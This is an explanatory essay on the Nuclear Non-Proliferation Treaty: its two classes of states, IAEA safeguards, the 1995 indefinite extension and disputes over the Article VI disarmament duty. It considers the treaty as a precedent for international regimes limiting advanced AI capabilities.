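# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of states as a precedent for AI capability hierarchies

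## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty is and why AI proposals cite it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is a 1968 international agreement meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It divides its members into two classes. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections to check that they comply. The treaty has 191 parties, nearly every country in the world. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

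A two-tier regime is a set of rules that permits a capability to some states and forbids it to the rest, which are its excluded states. Since 2023, several people who build advanced AI, and others who study its dangers, have pointed to the nuclear regime as a possible model for controlling it. Their interest stems from a forecast that did not come true.

### The expected spread of the bomb

By 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France had tested nuclear weapons, and many observers assumed that other countries would follow as soon as they could. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it had the physical ability. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, quotes Healey in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk and adds that from the 1950s a dozen countries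 seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons.

President John F. Kennedy gave the best-known warning at *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963. When a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons."

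The warning drew on a secret memorandum that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him on 12 February, according to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004). McNamara named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many more to become able to do so soon afterwards, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. But he also estimated how much each country wanted the bomb, and those estimates were less alarming. Canada, for example, could have tested a weapon within one or two years, sooner than any other newcomer except China, but he rated its motivation "very low."

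American intelligence agencies were less alarmed than the president. In the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), completed in June, they judged that eight countries besides France could build weapons and delivery systems within a decade, but that only China had started. (Their eight included Canada and Italy in place of McNamara's Australia and South Africa.) A minimal programme, producing one or two small bombs a year, would cost about $140–180 million up to the first test. Since many states could afford that, the agencies expected political and military motives to matter more than wealth or skill. They forecast no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. Burr (2012), in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, recounts that they held to this forecast in October 1964, days after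 China's first test. They were wrong about particular countries. In 1964 they thought Israel had probably not yet decided to build a bomb, although its prime minister had made the basic decisions two years earlier.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Four of McNamara's eight candidates (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually built weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its six. The other four (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) never did. Pakistan and North Korea also built weapons, though neither McNamara nor the intelligence agencies had listed them.

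The treaty accounts for less of this restraint than a comparison of 25 with nine would suggest. Kennedy's figure was a warning, which he gave while arguing for a test ban, and his own intelligence agencies expected far fewer. Robichaud lists other things that held states back: American and Soviet protection for allies that went without the bomb, export controls that tightened after India's test of 1974, sanctions and the threat of force, and a growing belief that respectable states do not seek nuclear weapons. In its early years, Robichaud writes, the treaty was "more signal than barrier." Still, the intelligence agencies had predicted in 1963 that although China would almost certainly refuse to sign an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and France and Israel might well stay out, its mere existence would inhibit other countries outside it and strengthen domestic opponents of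 the bomb.

### What the treaty provides

Kennedy got part of his test ban in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) records that France and China regarded the agreement as superpower hypocrisy and never signed it. Negotiators in Geneva began work in 1965 on a treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons. They finished in 1968, and the NPT entered into force in March 1970 with 43 parties. France and China did not join until 1992.

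The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, is a short text of eleven articles, eight of which matter most here.

- Article I: the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to get them.
- Article II: the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, and not to seek help in making them.
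- Article III: the non-nuclear-weapon states accept international safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and no party may supply them with such material, or with the special equipment for making it, unless safeguards apply.
- Article IV: all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that are able to must help others develop it.
- Article VI: every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.
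- Article VIII: the parties may amend the treaty, though only with the consent of all the nuclear-weapon states among them, and may meet every five years to review how it is working.
- Article IX: any state may join, and a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.
- Article X: a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and after 25 years a conference must decide by majority whether the treaty continues indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods.

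That conference met in 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely, so the NPT needs no renewal. The five-year interval in Article VIII is only for reviews. The latest review conference took place in 2026, and six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

People often describe the treaty as a bargain. The non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and open their nuclear industries to inspection. In exchange they get access to civilian technology, a promise of disarmament from the states that keep their weapons, and some assurance that their neighbours have accepted the same limits. The two sides' obligations differ in kind. Article II forbids specific acts from the day a state joins, whereas Article VI requires negotiation but sets no deadline.

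### The IAEA and safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, carries out the treaty's checks. Governments founded it in 1957, before the treaty existed, both to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to make sure that such use stayed peaceful. Its system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors verify that the declared material is where it should be and that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons.

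Inspection is necessary because civilian and military nuclear work overlap. The American agencies noted in 1963 that a plutonium programme for weapons is, in its earlier stages, "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program." Inspection is feasible because every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and come from a small number of recognisable plants. Inspectors can therefore track the material without having to track everyone who understands the physics.

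The system has two well-known weaknesses. The first is that, in its basic form, it covers only what a state has chosen to declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but it binds only the states that accept it, about 140 when Robichaud wrote. The second weakness is that Article IV of the treaty protects civilian programmes, including national plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so a state can get very close to a weapon without breaking any rule. Hedging means building up the means to acquire a forbidden capability quickly while staying within the rules, and by Robichaud's count some two dozen countries still hedge to some degree.

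### What an AI agreement could restrict

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of processing power, or compute, which comes from thousands of advanced chips installed in data centres. Few companies can design these chips and fewer can manufacture them, which gives governments something physical to count, license or withhold. Running a finished model also takes compute, but serving one user takes only a small fraction of what training did.

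The finished model is a set of computer files. Many developers keep the files on their own servers and sell access, which they can later limit or cut off. Others publish the files as open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall those copies.

An agreement could therefore limit who can buy advanced chips, how much compute a developer may use for one training run, who may operate a frontier model, or whether developers may publish the weights. Robichaud thinks compute is the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium and plutonium, since it is the scarce input and outsiders can locate and observe large clusters of servers. The resemblance is only partial, because observers who find a cluster still have trouble telling whether its owners are using it for good or ill.

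### The nuclear model in AI proposals

The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the comparison prominent in May 2023 when they wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts." Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also suggested the IAEA as a model for international oversight of AI. Researchers have since drafted agreements modelled on nuclear ones, some of which would restrict the most advanced systems to a few states or forbid them to everyone. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also compared AI to nuclear war, but only in the size of the danger, and it proposed no institution.

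The precedent appeals to people for two fairly clear reasons. First, most of the states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, which makes these weapons the main counterexample to the common assumption that a powerful technology will spread to everyone who wants it, whatever governments do. Second, the history suggests that weak rules can become stronger. Over about three decades, shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program helped turn the early NPT into the stricter regime of the 1990s.

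The comparison is disputed, even among people who find it useful. Robichaud points out that the IAEA can work because experts agree on which nuclear activities are dangerous and how to monitor them, and he saw no such agreement about AI.

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" also leaves unclear whether every country would face the same limits. In principle they could, since the IAEA is an inspectorate that existed for more than a decade before the NPT divided states into two classes. But inspectors need a rule to enforce, and the IAEA has mostly enforced one that binds some states and exempts others. A proposal modeled on the agency may reproduce that division, particularly if the states that already have frontier models write the terms.

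An AI nonproliferation regime is an agreement or set of controls to keep certain AI capabilities from spreading. Would such a regime create a permanent hierarchy, in which some states are allowed to build or use the most capable systems and others are not? And would the states at the bottom accept and obey the rules?

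## How the treaty fixed two classes of states

One sentence in Article IX(3) of the NPT divides its members into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The classification does not depend on whether a state has weapons now, how it has behaved since, or how dangerous its neighbours are.

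*Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a Soviet negotiator, traces the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state to a joint Soviet-American draft of 24 August 1967. The cut-off date, 1 January 1967, had passed almost eight months earlier, so no state could rush a test to qualify. The two superpowers wanted to make sure that a state which built a bomb later could not move up a class. The definition went into the final treaty unchanged.

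### What each class owes

Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states. They may not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", including each other. The article bans them from helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire weapons, but not from helping each other with weapon designs. It also doesn't limit how many weapons each of them makes.

Article II, which binds the non-nuclear-weapon states, covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so a state cannot avoid the ban by claiming that its device is for a peaceful purpose such as digging canals.

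The two classes also have different inspection duties. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 182 states had concluded such agreements by May 2023, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Each has instead made a "voluntary offer", under which it names some facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, explains the offers as a response to a commercial concern. Without them, a German company might have had to admit inspectors while an American competitor did not.

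In practice, the offers lead to little inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IAEA Safeguards* says that the United States gives the IAEA a list of sites without "direct national security significance" and may add or remove sites as it sees fit. More than 250 NRC-licensed facilities are eligible, and the IAEA selected and inspected 13 of them between 1980 and 2005. Hiroshima for Peace, drawing on the IAEA's annual report for 2019, lists only 11 facilities in all five countries that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material. Russia and the United States accounted for one storage site each. The five states may also withdraw material from safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded for 2024 that the safeguarded material in their selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or "had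 been withdrawn from safeguards".

Exempting the five nuclear-weapon states from safeguards has a reasonable defence. Safeguards exist to catch states that divert civilian material to weapons, and a state that is allowed to make weapons has no such diversion to hide. Inspecting all its civilian plants would cost a great deal and reveal little. But this defence works only for someone who already accepts the two classes, and it does not answer the complaint that inspections put other states' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Article III binds the five only through its rule on exports.

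### Hard cases

China and France were nuclear-weapon states under the treaty's definition for more than two decades before they joined, because both had tested before the cut-off. China qualified even though it took no part in the negotiations, and Kumar asks whether this was one reason why India refused to sign. France stayed away on principle. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a complaint from the French embassy in Washington, made while Charles de Gaulle was president, that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest". China joined in March 1992 and France in August, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Both entered as nuclear-weapon states without having to ask the existing members for that status.

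India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, more than seven years after the treaty's cutoff date. India called the device peaceful, but any nuclear explosive device counts under the treaty, so only the date kept India out of the class of nuclear-weapon states. The treaty therefore treats India as a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its arsenal, and India could join only by giving that arsenal up. After India and Pakistan both conducted nuclear tests in 1998, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution recalling that neither "can have the status" of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Nuclear suppliers later relaxed their trade rules for India, but this did not change its class. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* points out that the parties would have to amend the cutoff date to change it.

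Israel does not meet the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state for two reasons. It secretly built a bomb in 1967, according to Asterisk, and it has never openly tested one. Even if historians discovered that it had a finished weapon in 1966, it would not qualify without an explosion.

South Africa's case shows that the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state has little to do with possession. South Africa built six warheads, never exploded one, dismantled them all in 1989 and joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state on 10 July 1991. It did not disclose the weapons until 1993. It would have been in the same class if it had disclosed them immediately or had never built any.

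Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan are the most awkward cases, because they had belonged to the Soviet Union, which undoubtedly qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. When it broke up in 1991, some of its weapons were on their soil. Ukraine and Belarus had their own seats at the United Nations even in Soviet times, and in 1968 they asked Moscow whether they should sign the treaty. Timerbaev recalls that Moscow did not want them to sign as nuclear-weapon states, because that would increase the number of nuclear powers, or as non-nuclear-weapon states, because international inspectors would get access to all their nuclear work, so they did not sign. After independence, only Russia took over the Soviet Union's status, and the other three joined as non-nuclear-weapon states between July 1993 and December 1994 in return for economic and security assistance.

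A country does not become a nuclear-weapon state by having another country's weapons on its territory. This also applies to non-nuclear allies that host a nuclear power's bombs under nuclear-sharing arrangements. Whether those arrangements are lawful under Articles I and II is a long-running dispute, which the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* calls intractable.

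### Why the parties cannot easily change it

The fixed cutoff date keeps existing nuclear-weapon states in the upper class as well as keeping other states out. Under a literal reading of the treaty, a state that exploded a bomb before 1967 would remain a nuclear-weapon state even after destroying its last warhead. Neither Article II nor compulsory safeguards would bind it, so the parties would need a further agreement to make sure it stayed disarmed.

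They could in theory rewrite the definition, but Article VIII(2) makes this very hard. The procedure runs as follows.

1. One third of the parties may call a conference to consider an amendment.
2. The amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time.
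3. A majority of the parties must then ratify it, again including all of those states.
4. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that have ratified it.

All 186 non-nuclear-weapon states could vote for a change, and one of the five could still defeat it. The members of the IAEA board have the same power, but only while they sit on the board, whereas a nuclear-weapon state has it for as long as it remains a party. (China and France acquired their vetoes by joining in 1992.)

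Several non-nuclear-weapon states objected to this amendment procedure during the negotiations. The superpowers kept it because they feared that easier amendment would weaken the ban on new weapons. The procedure also gives the excluded states some protection. Under a rule that came from Romania, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so a majority cannot impose stricter duties on a state that refuses them. The parties have never amended the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* describes the rule as "effectively blocking any changes absent clear consensus".

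### The extension of 1995

For its first 25 years the treaty's future depended on a vote, which was its one weak point for the five. Neither superpower had wanted this, and their drafts of 1965 and 1967 set no time limit. Italy objected, with strong encouragement from West Germany, which had no seat at the talks. In 1965 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested that the states without nuclear weapons renounce them only for a fixed period, to keep up "pressure and persuasion" on the states that had them. Willy Brandt, his West German counterpart, later proposed a five-year term. Even a 25-year term worried some governments. Australia's prime minister opposed giving up the nuclear option for that long when nobody could know how the region would develop, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

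Under the compromise reached in January 1968, Article X requires a conference after 25 years. The parties could decide how long to extend the treaty, but they could not simply end it. A single short extension would still have ended it eventually, so the nuclear-weapon states needed the other members' support. The decision required a majority, which in 1995 meant about 90 votes.

Those votes did not look safe. According to Selezneva's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (2025), most of the parties had not decided what they wanted in the early 1990s. Onderco and Nuti brought many of the diplomats back together in 2018 to reconstruct the events. Their *Extending the NPT?* (2020) records that barely half of the parties attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994. The low turnout alarmed the Western governments, which were campaigning with Russia to make the treaty permanent.

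The main alternative came from within the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that had stayed outside the Cold War alliances. Many of its members favoured rolling periods of 25 years. In one version, the treaty would continue after each period unless a majority voted to end it. The other required a majority vote to continue. Malaysia's delegate argued that rolling periods would have made the treaty indefinite in effect while giving its members a legal basis for judging the performance of the five nuclear-weapon states (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995).

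The supporters of permanence tried to keep the movement from uniting behind that plan, sometimes by blunt methods. According to Onderco and Nuti, the White House asked Mexico's leaders to silence the head of their delegation and Venezuela's leaders to remove the head of theirs. Iran's delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states and their main allies had sought support "by any means possible".

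South Africa did more than anyone to change the outcome. President Bill Clinton had written to Nelson Mandela asking for his support, but du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, finds no sign that American pressure decided South Africa's position. Du Preez was a junior member of the delegation and attended the meeting in April 1995 at which Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president, surprised his own officials by arguing that the treaty was too important to risk on a limited extension. South Africa would support making the treaty permanent, together with a set of principles against which the parties could measure each other. Du Preez is not a neutral judge of his own country's role, but Canada's delegate, who led the campaign for permanence, also told the conference that South Africa had "made all the difference".

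Canada had meanwhile been collecting sponsors for a proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely. It tabled the text on behalf of 103 states, and eight more signed later. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote, which would have divided the parties in public. His wording for the decision stated that a majority favoured indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. States that disliked the majority's choice could still agree that the majority existed. The conference adopted the text without a vote on 11 May 1995, and Syria, Malaysia, Nigeria and Egypt then put their objections on the record.

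Permanence would probably have won an open vote, but the result of a secret one is harder to predict. Du Preez thinks victory in a real vote was "by no means a given". Some delegates told the South Africans that they had signed Canada's list without instructions from home. Two campaign groups surveyed the speeches and found between 63 and 73 delegations in favour of unconditional permanence, against about 92 that preferred something else or were undecided. The delegates of Malaysia and Nigeria also said that a free or secret vote would have gone differently. However, 111 governments had put their names to a formal proposal, and many would have found it awkward to vote against it openly.

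The other states got something in return. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes a package of three decisions and a resolution. Besides the extension, it contained a stronger review process with regular preparatory meetings, a list of principles that included several disarmament aims, and a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The five had made sure that the extension was not legally conditional, although Iran's delegate called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". They accepted the principles on the understanding that the treaty's duration would not depend on them, and the drafters put the three decisions on separate lines so that nobody would read one as a condition of another. The other states could protest if the five ignored the principles, but the treaty would continue.

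The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up their power to decide, as a group and on a known date, how long their own promises would last. Nigeria's delegate warned that permanence "removes the urge" to negotiate disarmament quickly. Syria's delegate warned that only the good faith of the nuclear-weapon states could now remedy the treaty's faults. Egypt objected because Arab states had accepted indefinite obligations while its neighbour Israel, which was outside the treaty, had accepted none.

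How strong this leverage was is less clear. The treaty also protects its non-nuclear members from each other, so they could not threaten to end the treaty without endangering their own security, which is largely why South Africa refused to do so. Du Preez concedes that permanence eroded the non-nuclear members' leverage. He adds that under a 25-year rollover the next decision would have fallen to the 2022 review conference, which agreed on nothing, and that another extension might have been impossible. Non-nuclear members still have weaker tools. Each may withdraw from the treaty, and any of them may refuse to approve a review conference's final document. Three review conferences in a row, most recently in 2026, have ended without one (Kimball 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*), but no state's legal duties changed as a result.

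### Class, power and the Security Council

The treaty's two classes determine what a state is allowed to do, whatever its power. The five nuclear-weapon states are all powerful, but so are some states in the other class. Germany has a larger economy than Britain, France or Russia and could have built a bomb decades ago, yet it is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India is also one under the treaty's terms, despite having nuclear weapons. A country can become richer or better armed, but nothing it does can change its class under Article IX.

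Nuclear-weapon status under the treaty is separate from the veto in the UN Security Council, though people also tend to confuse the two because the same five countries have both. When the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, the government in Taiwan still held China's permanent seat on the Council. It signed on the first day, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and did so as a state without nuclear weapons because it had never exploded a bomb. The two lists matched only after the government in Beijing, which already had the bomb, took over China's seat at the UN in 1971. The UN Charter lists the permanent members by name, but the NPT defines nuclear-weapon states by a criterion, so India would not become one by gaining a permanent seat.

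The Council veto also differs from nuclear-weapon status under the NPT in its effect. The veto lets a state block decisions about war, sanctions and peace, while NPT status exempts a state from a prohibition and carries a veto only over amendments. The two privileges reinforce each other in one respect, because a state that leaves the NPT must explain its reasons to the Security Council, where each of the five can block any response. Brazil and Romania tried to remove that requirement during the negotiations and failed.

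### Permanent recognition or a passing fact

Governments have disagreed since 1968 about what the division means. One view is that the treaty permanently recognises five legitimate nuclear powers. India complained, according to Raina (2022), that only the arsenals of those five would have the "exclusive sanction of law". Malaysia's delegate said in 1995 that extending the treaty indefinitely might be read as "legalizing nuclear-weapon States for eternity".

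On the other view, the treaty merely records which five states had the bomb in 1967 and forbids all others to acquire it while those five disarm. China, one of the five, took this position in 1995. Its delegate called the treaty unbalanced and said that the extension "should in no way be interpreted as perpetuating the prerogative" of the five. Dhanapala likewise told the conference that a permanent treaty did not mean "a permanence of unbalanced obligations".

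The text favours the second view. The definition in Article IX(3) begins "For the purposes of this Treaty", which limits it to this one agreement, and no article grants anyone a right to nuclear weapons. The preamble's aims include the "liquidation of all their existing stockpiles". So far, however, the first view has been the more accurate forecast. No date obliges the five to disarm, the treaty no longer needs renewing, and any one of them can veto a change to the definition. The division will last until the five choose to end it, and their only promise to negotiate towards that is in Article VI.

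## The disarmament promise of Article VI and its record

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave the negotiators in Geneva identical drafts of the treaty. The preamble declared an intention to end the nuclear arms race, but no article required the nuclear-weapon states to disarm or even to discuss disarmament. Article VI was added over the next seven months because other states insisted. It created a duty to negotiate, and governments have argued ever since about how much that duty requires.

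### The demand for balance

A 1961 UN resolution sponsored by Ireland proposed an agreement in which states with nuclear weapons would not pass them on and other states would not receive or build them. By 1965 the non-aligned states wanted something in return. The UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965), known as resolution 2028, called for a treaty with an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The treaty was also to be a step towards nuclear disarmament and towards general and complete disarmament, which meant abolishing all armed forces beyond those each country needed to keep order at home.

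The talks took place in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, where eight members belonged to neither Cold War alliance. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) describes how India, Sweden and others proposed that states renounce the bomb only alongside an end to all nuclear tests and to the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, and cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain replied that insisting on these measures would make a treaty impossible to negotiate.

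Most of the non-aligned states had never pressed the point very hard. Christopher Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that in their joint memorandum of September 1965 they asked only for a treaty "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce nuclear stocks. India and Egypt wanted a tighter link between the treaty and those steps, but the other six did not back them.

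Mexico proposed the compromise. Its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, told the committee in September 1967 that demanding specific measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence of a nonproliferation treaty". He proposed instead that the parties promise to pursue negotiations in good faith, which he admitted was an "imperfect obligation". His version still listed particular objectives. In their revised draft of January 1968, the superpowers dropped the list and combined the phrase about good faith with the general aims stated in the preamble. Sweden, which by then accepted that it would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" to promise agreements in advance, proposed amendments to tighten the wording. The article reached its final form on 11 March.

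India insisted on the package and rejected the treaty. It was already moving towards its own weapon, according to Harries, so its stated objection may not have been its main one.

The American allies Japan, Italy and West Germany also asked for a political commitment to disarmament, though they accepted that the treaty itself could not contain disarmament measures. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* quotes American memoranda on the non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", which US negotiators hoped to ease by placing some obligations on the nuclear states. Japan and West Germany were not entirely consistent, because while calling for disarmament they were also negotiating with Washington over the terms on which American nuclear weapons would protect them.

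Article IV addressed the other half of the demand, which was for technology. It confirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy and entitles every party to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties that help others must pay particular attention to developing countries. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a low charge that excluded research and development costs, but this service was never set up.

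Article IV probably required little sacrifice from the suppliers. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe et al., 2015) reviews research by the political scientist Dane Swango, who found that the United States was already helping other countries with civilian nuclear technology for its own reasons and carried on much as before. Suppliers also helped countries outside the treaty. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had not signed, power reactors and plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The offer of help appealed mainly to countries that nobody was worried about, since the countries most likely to build a bomb already had a nuclear industry.

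### Whether it was an exchange

Diplomats usually describe Articles IV and VI as what the nuclear-weapon states gave in return for everyone else's restraint, but historians who have worked in the archives are less sure. In Gavin's summary of the newer research, the superpowers colluded because each wanted to keep the bomb from friends and enemies alike, and it is not clear that either took its duties under the two articles very seriously. To limit the bomb's spread, they relied on other tools, including threats of sanctions and promises to defend their allies. Those promises made disarmament harder, because a state that protects others with nuclear weapons needs more of them. *Selected key documents from UK state papers* also notes that the negotiators gave the two articles little attention. British officials worried far more about nuclear sharing in NATO and about inspections.

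Jonathan Hunt's dissertation, *Into the bargain*, gives the states without nuclear weapons a larger role. It argues that the superpowers needed wide international consent to make the treaty legitimate, and that these states used that need to write their own preferences into it. The outcome, in his account, was both a hierarchy and a bargain. He is harsher about the results in his later book, *The Nuclear Club*, where he writes that the regime kept civilian nuclear technology from military use "by perpetuating hierarchy among nations". Sharp, in *Three key moments helped build the nuclear order. Time to revisit*, also holds that the negotiators of 1968 reached an understanding linking disarmament with non-proliferation. Officials of the nuclear powers made the same link at the time. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Geneva committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation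 treaty will not last".

The August 1967 draft had no Article VI and the March 1968 draft did, so the non-nuclear-weapon states did obtain something by bargaining. But no article releases them from their own promise if the nuclear-weapon states neglect theirs. Sweden tried to make a lack of disarmament an explicit ground for withdrawal, and the superpowers refused.

The exchange is therefore a fairly weak explanation of why states joined. Most of them gained more from their neighbours' restraint, or from an ally's protection, than they could expect from Article VI. The exchange better explains how governments could defend joining. Harries argues that a government could not easily renounce an option that others kept unless it could present the arrangement as a step towards a world in which nobody had it. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes the scholar William Walker making a similar point, that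 although the text was vague, the nuclear-weapon states held their arsenals as a "temporary trust" and everyone understood what those states were supposed to do.

### What the words require

Article VI is one sentence long. Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI*, calls it perhaps the most ambiguous provision in the treaty, and nearly every phrase in it has caused some dispute.

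- "Each of the Parties": the duty falls on every party, with or without nuclear weapons. Ford infers that non-nuclear-weapon states must do their share, for example by helping to stop new arms races before they start.
- "undertakes to pursue negotiations": Articles I, II and III use the same verb, "undertakes", for duties that everyone accepts as binding. What the parties undertake here, however, is to pursue negotiations. The sentence contains no promise to finish them.
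- "in good faith": a state that negotiates with no intention of agreeing would break the rule, though outsiders would have trouble proving it. As Ford asks, what country would own up to negotiating in bad faith?
- "on effective measures": the phrase is broader than "treaties", so cuts that a state makes on its own may count.
- "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date": this is the article's only reference to time, and it applies to the arms race alone.
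- "and to nuclear disarmament": there is no date, number or list of steps.
- "and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament": the preamble envisages the elimination of nuclear weapons "pursuant to" such a treaty. Ford concludes that the nuclear-weapon states need not reach zero until the whole world disarms. Against him, Article VI lists nuclear disarmament as a separate aim and does not make it wait for the other.

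### Effort or result

On the narrow reading, a state complies with Article VI if it makes an honest effort to negotiate, whatever the result. Ford, an American diplomat who worked on these questions, gives the fullest defence of this reading. He argues that the drafters wrote clear commands in Articles I to III and could have written here that the parties "shall conclude" negotiations. The preamble mentions only an "intention" to end the arms race, and it describes easing international tension as a way to make disarmament easier. The negotiators considered specific obligations and rejected them. Gerard Smith, one of the American negotiators, explained that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement", because nobody could predict how such negotiations would turn out.

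Ford also argues from logic that no state can guarantee a negotiation will succeed, because a negotiation needs at least two parties. If one state bargains honestly and its rival refuses every offer, it seems absurd to find the honest state in breach for failing to reach an agreement.

The broad reading of Article VI requires a result. Its main authority is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which answered the UN General Assembly's question about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges added, unanimously, that states must negotiate in good faith on complete nuclear disarmament and bring those talks "to a conclusion". They called this a twofold obligation and held that Article VI goes beyond conduct to require "a precise result".

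Some lawyers tend towards the same view. *The Meaning of Article VI*, a legal analysis, reads the article as a duty to negotiate "in order to achieve" the elimination of nuclear weapons, though it concedes that the duty's exact scope is uncertain. In a 2011 book on the treaty, nuclear law specialist Daniel Joyner argued that disarmament carries the same legal weight as non-proliferation, and that the nuclear-weapon states had interpreted the text as if it did not. Campaigners sometimes claim more than the court did. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says the court ruled that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal", but the passage it cites concerns their threat or use.

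Ford's reply is partly procedural. He treats the court's remarks on Article VI as a comment in passing, because advisory opinions do not bind anyone and nobody had asked the court what the article meant. Stephen Schwebel, one of the judges, had described the remarks in much the same way. This procedural argument lowers the remarks' authority but does not show that they are wrong.

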